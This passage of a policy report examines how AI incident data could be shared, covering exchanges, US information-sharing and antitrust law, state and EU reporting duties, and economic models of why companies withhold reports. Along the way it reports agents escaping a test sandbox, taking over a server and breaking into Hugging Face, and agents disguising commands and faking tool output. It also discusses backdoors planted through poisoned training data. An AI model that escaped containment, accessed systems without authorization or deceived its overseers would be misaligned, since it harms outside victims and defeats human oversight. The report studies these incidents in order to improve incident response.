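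The missing labs matter less when an ordinary company deploys an agent. The alliance's members include Visa, Capital One, BlackRock and Uber, which could supply harness logs from their own agents regardless of who developed the model. The online shop could report nearly everything about its incident without the developer's help. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* argues that the harness determines how an agent behaves in practice. If a member runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer may have no logs to share.

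Only the developer of a hosted model can search for behaviour reported by one customer among its other customers, or say what changed in the latest version. An exchange made up of deployers and vendors could warn that three shops had seen agents misread a help page, but it couldn't easily find out how common the problem was.

### Government and non-profit channels

In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security. An ISAC is a membership body through which companies in one sector exchange security information. The AI-ISAC would instead share information about threats to AI across critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and finance.

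It is doubtful that the AI-ISAC existed by 2026, since *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) still recommended that the department establish one. Under that proposal, frontier developers and national security agencies would use it to share intelligence in both directions. Including developers would matter because the Action Plan's emphasis on critical infrastructure doesn't guarantee them a place.

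Banerjee and Aarne are mainly concerned with secret changes to a model, such as a backdoor that makes it write insecure code when it sees a certain phrase. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Developers collect training data from many of the same public sources, so one poisoned code repository could affect several of them. If one developer found the repository, the others could search their own training data for its address. An intelligence agency might know who created it.

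Security vendors would be useful here too. *AI Integrity* opens with a scenario in which Chinese operatives phish a developer's engineers, steal their passwords and study the company's data filters. They then publish poisoned code that can get past those filters, and the developer discovers the result nine months after releasing the model. A vendor might have seen the stolen passwords in use during the first week, but it wouldn't have known that the intruders had studied the filters unless the developer told it. With both pieces of information, someone could have asked before the model's release why the intruders were interested in the filters.

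Companies can already report incidents through two channels. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a playbook in January 2025 that sets out what AI companies and their customers can voluntarily tell it about incidents and vulnerabilities, and how it may share that information. MITRE has run an AI Incident Sharing initiative since October 2024, in which organizations submit incidents and participating companies receive anonymized versions. Its purpose is close to SAFE's. The main thing SAFE's draft would add is an obligation for developers to report incidents and keep their logs, which neither channel imposes.

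Researchers have proposed a central body to handle flaws as well as incidents. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommended an organization that would receive reports about AI systems, sort them by urgency and coordinate the companies involved. More than a year later, Zhu and colleagues found that reporting a flaw to one developer still didn't make it faster to report it to another. Even experienced researchers often didn't know where to send reports, and many jailbreaks ended up on social media. FLARE-AI, the reporting form Zhu and colleagues created, could supply a central body with reports, but that body would still need staff.

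Frontier developers and security vendors already work together on ordinary software flaws. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a project whose participants include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Cisco, Zscaler, Nvidia and two banks, Citi and JPMorganChase. They share a response team that finds, fixes and discloses vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. This suggests that the labs don't object in principle to the Linux Foundation as a host or to Nvidia as a fellow member. But Akrites is only weak evidence that the same companies would share incidents such as an agent's break-in. A break-in embarrasses the agent's developer and may have no fix, whereas a flaw in an open-source library is usually someone else's mistake and has a fix that everyone can install.

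In August 2026, OpenAI also joined more than 130 companies in calling for a coordinated response to AI-enabled security threats. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that the call urged companies and public bodies to prepare collective action, and that it came after the breaches involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The call is a sign of political support for cooperation, but it doesn't by itself give a victim anyone to contact or require a developer to keep a trace.

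### Model access for defenders

Labs also make individual arrangements with organizations that defend networks, mainly to provide access to their models rather than to share information. The best example is OpenAI's Daybreak initiative, through which OpenAI gives selected defenders models with advanced cyber abilities for reviewing software, investigating suspicious activity and testing fixes.

Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO had used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That equals the text in the earlier storage example's 30,000 hypothetical agent runs, so similar access could let an exchange read a useful share of its members' traces. OpenAI also works with the EU's cybersecurity agency and with national agencies in France, Germany and Poland.

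The Polish case shows what information such a programme can produce. The News International's *OpenAI partners with Poland’s NASK to strengthen AI safety* reports that CERT Polska, Poland's national response team, used OpenAI's models to discover six critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik's router software. MikroTik then issued fixes. CERT Polska passed the information to MikroTik, as it would have if a person had found the flaws. The information concerned MikroTik's software and included nothing about break-ins by OpenAI's agents.

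A defender's logs may reach the lab when an analyst asks a hosted model to examine them. The lab is then handling a customer's data, which it may have promised not to use for anything else, so this still isn't an exchange. OpenAI could add incident data to Daybreak by giving its partners indicators from its own investigations and asking them to search for matches. As these outlets describe them, neither the NATO work nor CERT Polska's discovery included such sharing.

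OpenAI's later agreement with NASK, the research institute that runs CERT Polska, might come closer. NASK will help evaluate OpenAI's models and look for weaknesses in their safeguards. One institute would have both test results from a frontier developer and incident reports from Polish networks. If an agent in a real attack behaved as a model had in testing, NASK would be more likely than most to recognize it, provided the agreement lets its evaluators talk to its response team. The Standard's *OpenAI and Poland NASK collaborate on AI safety research* reports that OpenAI also wants the United States to work with other countries on technical standards for frontier AI. The News International says OpenAI wants these standards to cover incident reporting.

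### The channels side by side

The table compares the channels that could carry incident data. It leaves out Akrites, which handles software flaws, and Daybreak, which provides access to models.

| Channel | Members | Content | Deadlines | Legal protection | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Frontier developers | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Sharing is voluntary | A contract that limits use, with terms meant to satisfy antitrust law | In use; signed in March 2025 |
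| SAFE | Developers, deployers, vendors, researchers and others, with governments as observers | Incidents, certain near misses and the evidence behind them | As soon as possible for affected parties; 72 hours for customers; four business days; 30 days; 90 days | No formal safe harbour | Apparently still a draft |
| AI-ISAC | Critical infrastructure sectors; the place of developers is unclear | Information about threats to AI | Not set in the Action Plan | Not set in the Action Plan | Proposed in July 2025; no clear sign that it operates |
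| CISA's playbook | AI companies and their customers | Incidents and vulnerabilities | Sharing is voluntary | The 2015 information-sharing law, where it applies | Published in January 2025 |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Participating companies; others can submit | Anonymized incidents | Sharing is voluntary | Anonymity, but no special immunity | Launched in October 2024 |

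## Legal protection, reporting duties and competition law

SAFE's draft provides for confidential reporting but has no formal safe harbour, a legal rule that limits how others can use information against a company that shared it in good faith. Its members would therefore have to rely on general law, which in the United States is mainly the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act predates AI agents but covers more of an AI incident than its age would suggest. However, it protects a company only for sharing evidence of a break-in, not from liability for the break-in itself.

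### What the 2015 Act protects

The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, allows a company to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with any other company or with the federal government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A defensive measure is something that detects or blocks an attack, such as a detection rule. A developer can therefore send an indicator to CrowdStrike without involving the government. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss lawsuits over sharing or receiving such information. Other protections depend on who receives the information.

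| Protection | Sharing with another company | Sharing with the federal government |
|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over the sharing itself | Yes | Yes, mostly through a Homeland Security channel |
| Exemption from antitrust law | Yes | Not needed |
| Legal privilege survives | The Act is silent | Yes |
| Exemption from public-records requests | Not needed | Yes |
| Limits on use by regulators | No | Yes, for "lawful activities" |

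The sharing must serve a cybersecurity purpose, and the company must first remove unrelated personal information. Both sides must protect the data against unauthorized access. A recipient must also obey lawful restrictions the sender sets, so a label such as TLP:AMBER+STRICT could have legal force if the sender makes it a condition of sharing.

The Act creates no duty to share information, warn others or act on an alert. That should reassure a security vendor that receives thousands of alerts and will miss some. Acting on an alert carries more risk, because, as WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set To Expire* (2025) points out, the Act protects companies from lawsuits for monitoring networks but not for operating defensive measures. If a vendor loaded a faulty detection rule and cut off a legitimate retailer, the retailer could still sue.

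Congress has let the Act lapse twice. It first expired on 30 September 2025, and about six weeks later Congress revived it through 30 January 2026, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. It lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed a renewal, which Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) describes as retroactive to the original expiry. Congress then put another extension into a stopgap funding bill, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The same article reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address free speech.

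In early December 2026 the Act was in force, but only until 11 December. Industry groups wanted an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The House had included an extension in its annual defence bill, along with a definition of AI. The Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*).

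The practical effect of the protections is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) warns that companies may share less without them, but Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* says the 2025 lapse seems to have had a limited effect on sharing. That lapse lasted only six weeks, and companies may have expected Congress to cover the gap retroactively. Losing the protections is a greater risk for a new exchange, because lawyers have to approve an arrangement that nobody has used before. Industry associations told Congress that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for finding and patching vulnerabilities, would be at risk without the Act.

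### An agent trace under the Act

The Act doesn't specifically address AI, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but its definitions are broad. Under U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" things such as a vulnerability, a method of defeating a security control, the harm from an incident, or any other attribute of a cybersecurity threat. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data.

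This definition depends on the action and makes no exception for an intruder that belongs to the company sharing the information. Even "malicious reconnaissance" doesn't require malice, because the statute defines it as probing or monitoring a system for weaknesses in connection with a known or suspected threat. So the online shop could probably share facts about its own agent's login as indicators, although STIX has no suitable label for the shop. The words "may result" also seem to cover near misses, such as a login that the payment processor's servers reject.

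The word "necessary" is more of a problem, because most of a trace isn't needed to describe the threat.

| Part of the shop's trace | Is it an indicator? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The login, the cloud address and the 212 requests | Very likely | They describe the unauthorized access |
| The location of the old password file | Very likely | An exposed password is a vulnerability |
| The wording of the help page | Probably | It helps explain how the agent came to log in |
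| What the agent took from the servers | A description, yes; the card details, probably not | The definition covers a description of stolen information |
| The system prompt and recorded reasoning | Uncertain | They explain the behaviour, but the processor can block the login without them |
| The rest of the run | Probably not | It concerns the shop's own website |

The shop would be safest sending a short extract with a sentence on why each part is necessary. An extract like this would have been enough to match OpenAI's findings with Hugging Face's, but not for METR to investigate the agents' motives. Companies that want to pool full traces need a contract for the material the Act does not cover.

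Some of what frontier developers share probably doesn't count as an indicator under the Act. For example, a user might find a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The prompt defeats a safeguard, but the Act defines a security control as something that protects an information system or its information, and the model's refusal protects people from disease. The Act also excludes actions that only violate consumer terms of service. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers biological and chemical risks, so its members can't rely on the Act for everything they exchange.

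### What a company still risks

If the shop reports its incident to SAFE, the Act would stop the processor from suing over the report, but not over the 212 requests. In a suit over the requests, the processor's lawyers could also ask a court to order the shop or SAFE to hand over the report. The Congressional Research Service lists protection from disclosure in court proceedings among the Act's benefits, but the statute's explicit exemptions concern public-records laws and information that governments receive. A company can't safely assume that they cover a private exchange's files.

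Sharing incident data with the government can also expose a company to regulation or prosecution. The U.S. Code bars federal, state and local governments from using the information to regulate a company's "lawful activities", but a break-in may not be one. Another section lets federal agencies use the information to prosecute several kinds of crime, including offences under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute says a foreign state that had done what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face would likely have violated that law. A case against OpenAI would be much harder, since a prosecutor would have to show that a person intended the access.

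Companies have good reason to expect investigations. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced one into the Hugging Face breach, and that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI with little success. It is unknown whether this has made any lab share less. OpenAI did restrict its outside investigators, who agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. They covered only 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. OpenAI may have set these limits because it was worried about lawsuits, or because it wanted answers quickly.

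Legal privilege lets a company withhold from court certain communications with its lawyers and material it prepares for a lawsuit. This is one reason companies have their lawyers hire the forensic investigators after a breach. CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI may have had this purpose too, since part of it assisted OpenAI's lawyers. The protection is unreliable even if the company shares nothing. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a report by the security company Mandiant to customers suing over a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

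Giving a privileged report to an outsider can end the privilege. The Act prevents this when the recipient is the federal government, but it has no such rule for a private exchange or a security vendor. But privilege doesn't normally protect the underlying facts. The shop could write a factual record for SAFE, with times, accounts and requests, and a separate analysis for its lawyers of its legal responsibility. It would lose little by sharing the record, because the processor could probably obtain those facts in a lawsuit.

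Confidentiality clauses are another obstacle, because the Act doesn't override contracts between companies. If a testing company has promised a developer that it will keep all results secret, the Act gives it no clear right to warn another developer about them. A customer's contract may also stop a developer from sharing prompts. Companies can fix this when they sign or renew a contract by adding a clause that lets either side give an exchange the technical facts of any unauthorized access within 24 hours, without naming the other. Irregular could have warned all its customers in July, without waiting for any of them to go public, if its contracts had included such clauses.

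### Exchange between rivals

US antitrust law allows rivals to exchange information but forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. An exchange therefore becomes risky when it helps companies coordinate their prices, output or customers. In April 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans.

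The 2015 Act turned much of this reassurance into an antitrust exemption. Companies may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. The exemption might cover Anthropic's engineers if they helped OpenAI read a complete trace to investigate a break-in, because "assistance" is a broader term than "indicator". The protection from other lawsuits would not cover the whole trace.

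The antitrust exemption doesn't permit price-fixing, boycotts, or the sharing of prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. An AI incident record could easily contain some of this information. A list of affected accounts may amount to a customer list, and a trace from an unreleased model may reveal what a developer plans to sell next. An exchange can reduce the problem by sending account names only to the companies that must act on them and replacing the names of unreleased models with labels.

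The ban on boycotts matters when several members have trouble with the same supplier. An exchange could tell its members that a testing company's environments were open to the internet. If the members then agreed to stop hiring that company, they could be organizing a boycott, so each member should decide alone whether to keep hiring it.

The labs don't seem to have needed a special antitrust exemption to share incidents, since the Frontier Model Forum doesn't mention one when it describes its members' agreement. SAFE could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would currently challenge a plan. The letter wouldn't stop private lawsuits, but it might reassure cautious lawyers.

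Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown in AI development. The 2015 Act wouldn't protect an agreement between their employers to delay new models, because the companies would be restricting what they sell. They might well need a new law. It would therefore be sensible to keep discussions about the pace of development out of an incident exchange, so that doubts about one don't delay the other. The Act also has no effect on EU competition law, so a European authority could examine the incident exchange separately.

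### Reporting duties and the Hugging Face breach

Several laws require frontier developers to report incidents to a government. They differ in what they cover, and none does much to get a warning to other companies.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Whether lessons reach other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services; an authority such as the police in the urgent case | Through an anonymized annual summary |
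| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | The same definition as California's | 72 hours in New York | State agencies | Not directly |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious harm to people, rights, property or critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay; five days for a cybersecurity breach under the code | The European AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No duty to share them routinely |
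| Proposed FRONTIER Act | Unauthorized access to weights, deception of the developer, loss of control, or catastrophic harm | 72 hours | The US Department of Commerce | No clear route |

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

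*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines that threshold. Nobody was hurt, so only the deception trigger could apply. It requires that the model deceived its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, that it did so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. In July, the two lawyers thought the breach might have met some of these conditions but found it far less clear that it met all of them.

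The evidence of deception became stronger a month later, when METR reported that agents had disguised commands and faked tool output. The exclusion for evaluations is more disputed. KQED says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, because the wording excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and they note that ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking.

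The remaining criterion is catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines by events such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The breach showed that agents could cooperate to enter a company's servers, but that is far from showing that they could cause harm on that scale. Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible. However, the duty to report depends on the developer's own judgment of the risk, even though the report is supposed to help others judge it. The New York and Illinois laws would raise the same problem because they use the same definition.

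OpenAI notified the authorities in the EU, according to GovAI. Under the code, a notice would have been due around 25 July if the five-day limit ran from when OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source. The duty to notify may not have covered the whole incident, because the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and this may exclude what OpenAI's unreleased research model did. GovAI also points out that EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

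The FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would probably have covered the breach. Its loss-of-control trigger doesn't require any harm, so the bill might have required a report even before the breach, if taking over an internal server counts as loss of control. OpenAI's responders found the package server takeover on 5 July, so that report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. But it would have gone to the Department of Commerce, which would have had no obvious reason to call Hugging Face. The bill would also override the reporting rules in California, New York and Illinois, and it gives the department no power to demand further documents.

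A separate federal rule would require victims in critical infrastructure sectors to report substantial incidents to the cybersecurity agency CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred. The rule was still under White House review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* lists information technology among the sectors and says most small businesses would be exempt. If the rule had applied to Hugging Face, CISA would probably have received a report about an unidentified agent. Someone could have matched that report with OpenAI's, but only if CISA and the Department of Commerce had compared their files.

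Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass reports to vulnerable companies. They criticize state laws that restrict what a state may share from assessments of a developer's internal models. They note that the EU AI Act allows confidential exchange with other countries that sign an agreement, so a European report could help a company in the United States. For urgent cases, they suggest a short notice, much like the 24-hour alert that SAFE lacks, followed by a full report.

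### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's September 2026 brief tries to close these gaps. It recommends that lawmakers do the following:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an action to an agent.
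5. Specify what data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and make sure that lessons reach the whole industry.

Extending reporting duties to near misses and internal evaluations would have made the biggest difference in July 2026. OpenAI would then have had to report the takeover of the package server, whatever it showed about catastrophic risk. An independent investigator with legal powers could then have asked why OpenAI resumed its tests two days later, a question METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine. An earlier version of California's SB 53 came closer to this by including independent audits, but lawmakers dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

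The Frontier Model Forum would object to mandatory reporting of near misses, because it worries that broad triggers would bury serious reports under trivial ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents in its working definition, but it doesn't claim that regulators could use this definition unchanged. Lawmakers could limit the number of reports, as SAFE could, by requiring them only for a few specific kinds of near miss and leaving the rest to voluntary exchange.

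GovAI's last recommendation matters most to security vendors, because a report to a government helps a vendor write a detection rule only if someone passes on the technical details. A law could require the authority that receives the report to send a redacted version to an exchange within a few days, unless an investigator gives a written reason for delay.

### A safe harbour for the report

GovAI and the Forum both want legal protection for companies that share information. Without it, the shop's lawyers would want to delete its most useful admission, that its engineer opened the warning six hours late, from any report that the processor could later quote in court. Other shops would then learn that an agent broke in, but not that someone could have stopped it sooner.

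A safe harbour that cancelled liability for any reported incident would go too far, because a developer could run risky tests, report each break-in on time and leave the victims to bear the losses. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from an AI policy institute, combines safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The penalties would discourage false reports, but a company that accurately reported its own carelessness could still escape liability.

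It would be better to protect the report and leave the conduct exposed:

| Matter | Rule |
|---|---|
| The report and the exchange's analysis | Nobody may use them as evidence against the company that reported |
| Original logs, emails and witnesses | Courts and regulators can obtain them as before |
| Legal privilege | Sharing the report doesn't waive it |
| Confidentiality clauses | They can't block the technical facts needed for a warning |
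| Notice to victims | Still compulsory, and victims may use the notice in court |
| Conditions | A prompt and honest report, with the logs preserved |
| Loss of protection | Deliberate falsehood, concealment or destruction of evidence |

In the shop's case, the processor could not show a court the report to SAFE, but it could still demand the harness log, which records when the warning came and when the engineer opened it. The shop could not refuse on the grounds that it had also sent the log to SAFE.

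The OpenAI case is a harder one for this design. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. Suppose it had reported the package server takeover on 6 July. Reporting that warning sign would not excuse OpenAI for continuing. Hugging Face could not use the report to prove what OpenAI knew, but it could use the responders' messages and the record of who approved the restart.

The design's weakness is that it gives a company little reason to report an incident that nobody else would notice. Let L be what the company must pay the victim if the incident comes to light, q the chance that this happens without a report, and P the penalty for hiding it. If a report always leads to full payment, then:

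```
cost of silence    =  q × (L + P)
cost of reporting  =  L

reporting is cheaper when  P > L × (1 − q) / q
```

For a break-in that did $5 million of damage and had a 10 percent chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $45 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery were 50 percent, a penalty just above $5 million would be enough. These figures are only a rough guide, because companies also care about their reputations and their employees' consciences. But they suggest that a safe harbour works much better alongside GovAI's proposals on attribution and data preservation, because both make a hidden incident more likely to be discovered.

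Most of this protection would require legislation, because a private agreement can't stop an outside victim or a court from using a report. SAFE could still provide some of it by contract. Its members could promise not to use one another's reports as evidence, and agree in advance which technical facts their confidentiality clauses allow them to share. These terms would protect the shop from the processor if both were members, but not from a cardholder whose details the agent had read.

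## Why companies withhold incident data, and what earlier schemes achieved

A company may keep its incidents to itself even if the other members of an exchange promise not to use its reports in court. Writing a report takes engineers away from other work and reveals a failure to rivals, while most of the benefit goes to others. Economists have modelled this problem in computer security since the early 2000s, and people in aviation, the US government and banking have tried to solve it.

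### The sharing game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each learn something useful about an incident every month. Sharing it lowers the sharer's payoff by 3, through staff time, legal review and embarrassment, and raises the other developer's by 5. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
| A withholds | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

If B shares, A gets 5 by withholding and 2 by sharing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses 3 by sharing. A therefore does better by withholding, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both withhold and get 0, although each would get 2 if both shared. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and goodwill between the two security teams doesn't remove it unless it changes the payoffs.

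Repeated dealing can sustain sharing, for example if each developer shares until the other withholds once, and then never shares again. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a gain of 1 next month. It is below 1 because companies prefer early gains and the arrangement might end.

```
sharing every month    =  2 + 2δ + 2δ² + ...  =  2 / (1 − δ)
withholding right away =  5 + 0 + 0 + ...     =  5

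sharing pays when  2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5,  so  δ ≥ 0.6
```

At a discount factor of 0.8, sharing is worth 10 and withholding 5. At 0.5, sharing is worth 4, less than withholding. Sharing is worth more when the discount factor exceeds the cost divided by the benefit. If legal protection and better redaction cut the cost from 3 to 1, this threshold would fall from 0.6 to 0.2.

A threshold of 0.6 looks easy to meet, since most companies expect to be in business next month. But the calculation assumes that B notices at once when A withholds something. If B notices with probability p each month, A can keep collecting 5 until B catches it:

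```
withholding every month  =  5 / (1 − δ(1 − p))

sharing pays when  p ≥ 3(1 − δ) / 2δ
```

With a discount factor of 0.9, B has to notice at least one in six withheld incidents. That may be too much to expect with AI agents, since even some of the organizations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed. A month without incidents also looks the same as a month in which one was withheld, so a strict partner could punish an honest company that had nothing to report.

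An exchange can change the game more directly by giving information only to members that contribute. If B shares, A now gets 0 instead of 5 by withholding, so it does better to share. If B withholds, A should still withhold, because a lone sharer loses 3. A should therefore share if it thinks there is at least a 60 percent chance that B will. The exchange can lower that threshold by keeping A's report sealed until B has sent one too. If 2 of the 3 units lost come from B reading the report, a lone sharer then loses only 1, and A should share if it thinks the chance is at least one in three.

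Under this rule, members could send worthless reports to keep their access, and a company with no incidents would have nothing to send. The rule would also do harm when a warning is urgent. If an exchange had refused to show OpenAI the server name from Hugging Face's logs because OpenAI hadn't contributed, that would mainly have hurt Hugging Face. It seems better to send urgent indicators to anyone who might recognize them, and to reserve the detailed analysis, tests and traces for contributors.

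The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit group of security vendors that includes Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, requires each member to supply a minimum amount of threat data. Rivals can evidently accept such a rule, although malware samples are easier to count than incident reports and don't embarrass the company that supplies them.

### What the economic models add

The simple game treats the cost of sharing as given, but *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) found that companies would withhold data even if sharing cost nothing. In its model, two firms each choose how much to spend on security, and each also benefits from any spending the other shares. In the simplest version, a shared dollar protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own.

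| | A spends | B spends | Protection of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both share half | 6.67 | 6.67 | 10 |
| Only B shares half | 5 | 10 | 10 |

If both share, they get the same protection for a third less money. But A can reduce its spending further, to 5, by keeping its own findings secret. When A shares, B relies on A's work and spends less, which leaves B with less to share. If A stops, B has to spend 10 again and A benefits because B has more to share. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share and have no other incentive, they will share nothing.

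The model also suggests that sharing does not always improve security. In one of the paper's examples, a breach would cost a firm 100. On its own, the firm spends 9 on security and has a 10 percent chance of a breach. With enough help from its partner, it spends 4 and the chance falls to 5 percent. In another example, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still comes out ahead because it saves more on security than it loses from the added risk of a breach.

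That second result is more worrying in AI than in the model, where each company bears its own losses. When a developer's agent breaks out of a test, much of the damage can fall on an outsider such as Hugging Face. A developer that spent less on containment because an exchange supplied warnings could save money while exposing others to more risk. An exchange should therefore require members to maintain basic controls as well as share incident data.

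Gordon and colleagues suggest correcting the incentives by having the exchange charge each firm for the other's actual losses and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if both behaved well. For example, if B would lose $10 million in a breach and would have a 5 percent chance of one when both firms behave well, A would receive $500,000 and pay $10 million if the breach happened. A would then care about B's losses as much as its own. The full scheme requires data on every member's possible losses and how spending affects them, and a lab is unlikely to agree to pay for a rival's break-in. A smaller version, such as lower membership fees for firms that submit useful reports, would be more realistic.

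The paper deliberately leaves out competition for customers, though it notes that if a firm gains sales when its rival suffers a breach, that alone is a reason not to help the rival. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, built their model around competition and reached a more hopeful result. In the model, two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, then set prices. Sharing makes customers more confident in both firms' products, so both can sell more and have less need to cut prices. If one firm shares or invests more, the other does the same.

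In this model, sharing is worth more to large firms and to firms with similar products, which describes the main AI labs quite well. A firm that publicly commits to sharing before its rival decides also shares more than it would if both decided at the same time, because it knows its rival will follow. In summer 2026, OpenAI disclosed first, and Anthropic, Meta and Google did so later. This order is weak support for the model, since the shared supplier and press attention could also explain it.

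Gal-Or and Ghose get this result only if one firm's openness raises sales across the industry enough to outweigh the damage from leaks and bad publicity. The incentive can disappear if customers instead leave a company that admits a breach for its competitor. Sharing also becomes less attractive when it lowers a rival's cost per unit, because the rival can then cut its prices. A general warning about open internet connections wouldn't lower a rival's costs, but a set of traces that helped it run reliable agents might.

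### Commercial motives in the AI market

The labs have said little about why they keep particular incidents or details to themselves, so accounts of their motives mix statements with guesswork.

| Possible motive | What is on record | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding model details | OpenAI withheld the exact length of the transcripts that METR read | That rivals could have learned something valuable from it |
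| Avoiding lawsuits | A policy analyst warned that incident reporting could invite litigation | That this fear kept a lab from sharing in 2026 |
| Protecting clients | Irregular says it waited for its customers to speak first | That it also feared losing business |
| Selling threat intelligence | Vendors charge customers for it | That they would hold back AI incidents to protect these sales |
| Influencing AI rules | Nvidia's policy head linked the alliance behind SAFE to debates over regulation | That the main closed-model labs stayed out for this reason |

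In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute think tank, said that very broad reporting rules would burden companies and collect information of little use. In the same article, Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, argued that a well-designed system would reduce legal risk, because a company that had learned from others' incidents and made improvements could show a court that it had acted reasonably.

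They may both be right, about different companies. A company that received a warning and fixed the problem has good evidence for its defence, but if it ignored the warning, the other side's lawyers can show when it knew about the problem. The online shop from the earlier examples, whose engineer opened an alert six hours late, would probably side with Thierer. Careless companies therefore have the most to lose from joining an exchange, although others could learn a lot from their incidents.

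Concern for reputation can also give companies a reason to publish as well as to withhold. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good safety statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm done by the least responsible one. A careful lab would therefore gain from publishing comparable figures. But the first lab to publish looks worse than its rivals until they publish too, so all the labs would do better to release their figures on an agreed date.

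Security vendors have an incentive to withhold incident data because they sell it. A customer who pays CrowdStrike for early knowledge of an attack may see less reason to pay if an exchange distributes the same knowledge for free. Delaying part of the release could reduce this conflict. A vendor might immediately give the exchange the few indicators needed to stop an attack, then share its full analysis 30 days after customers receive it.

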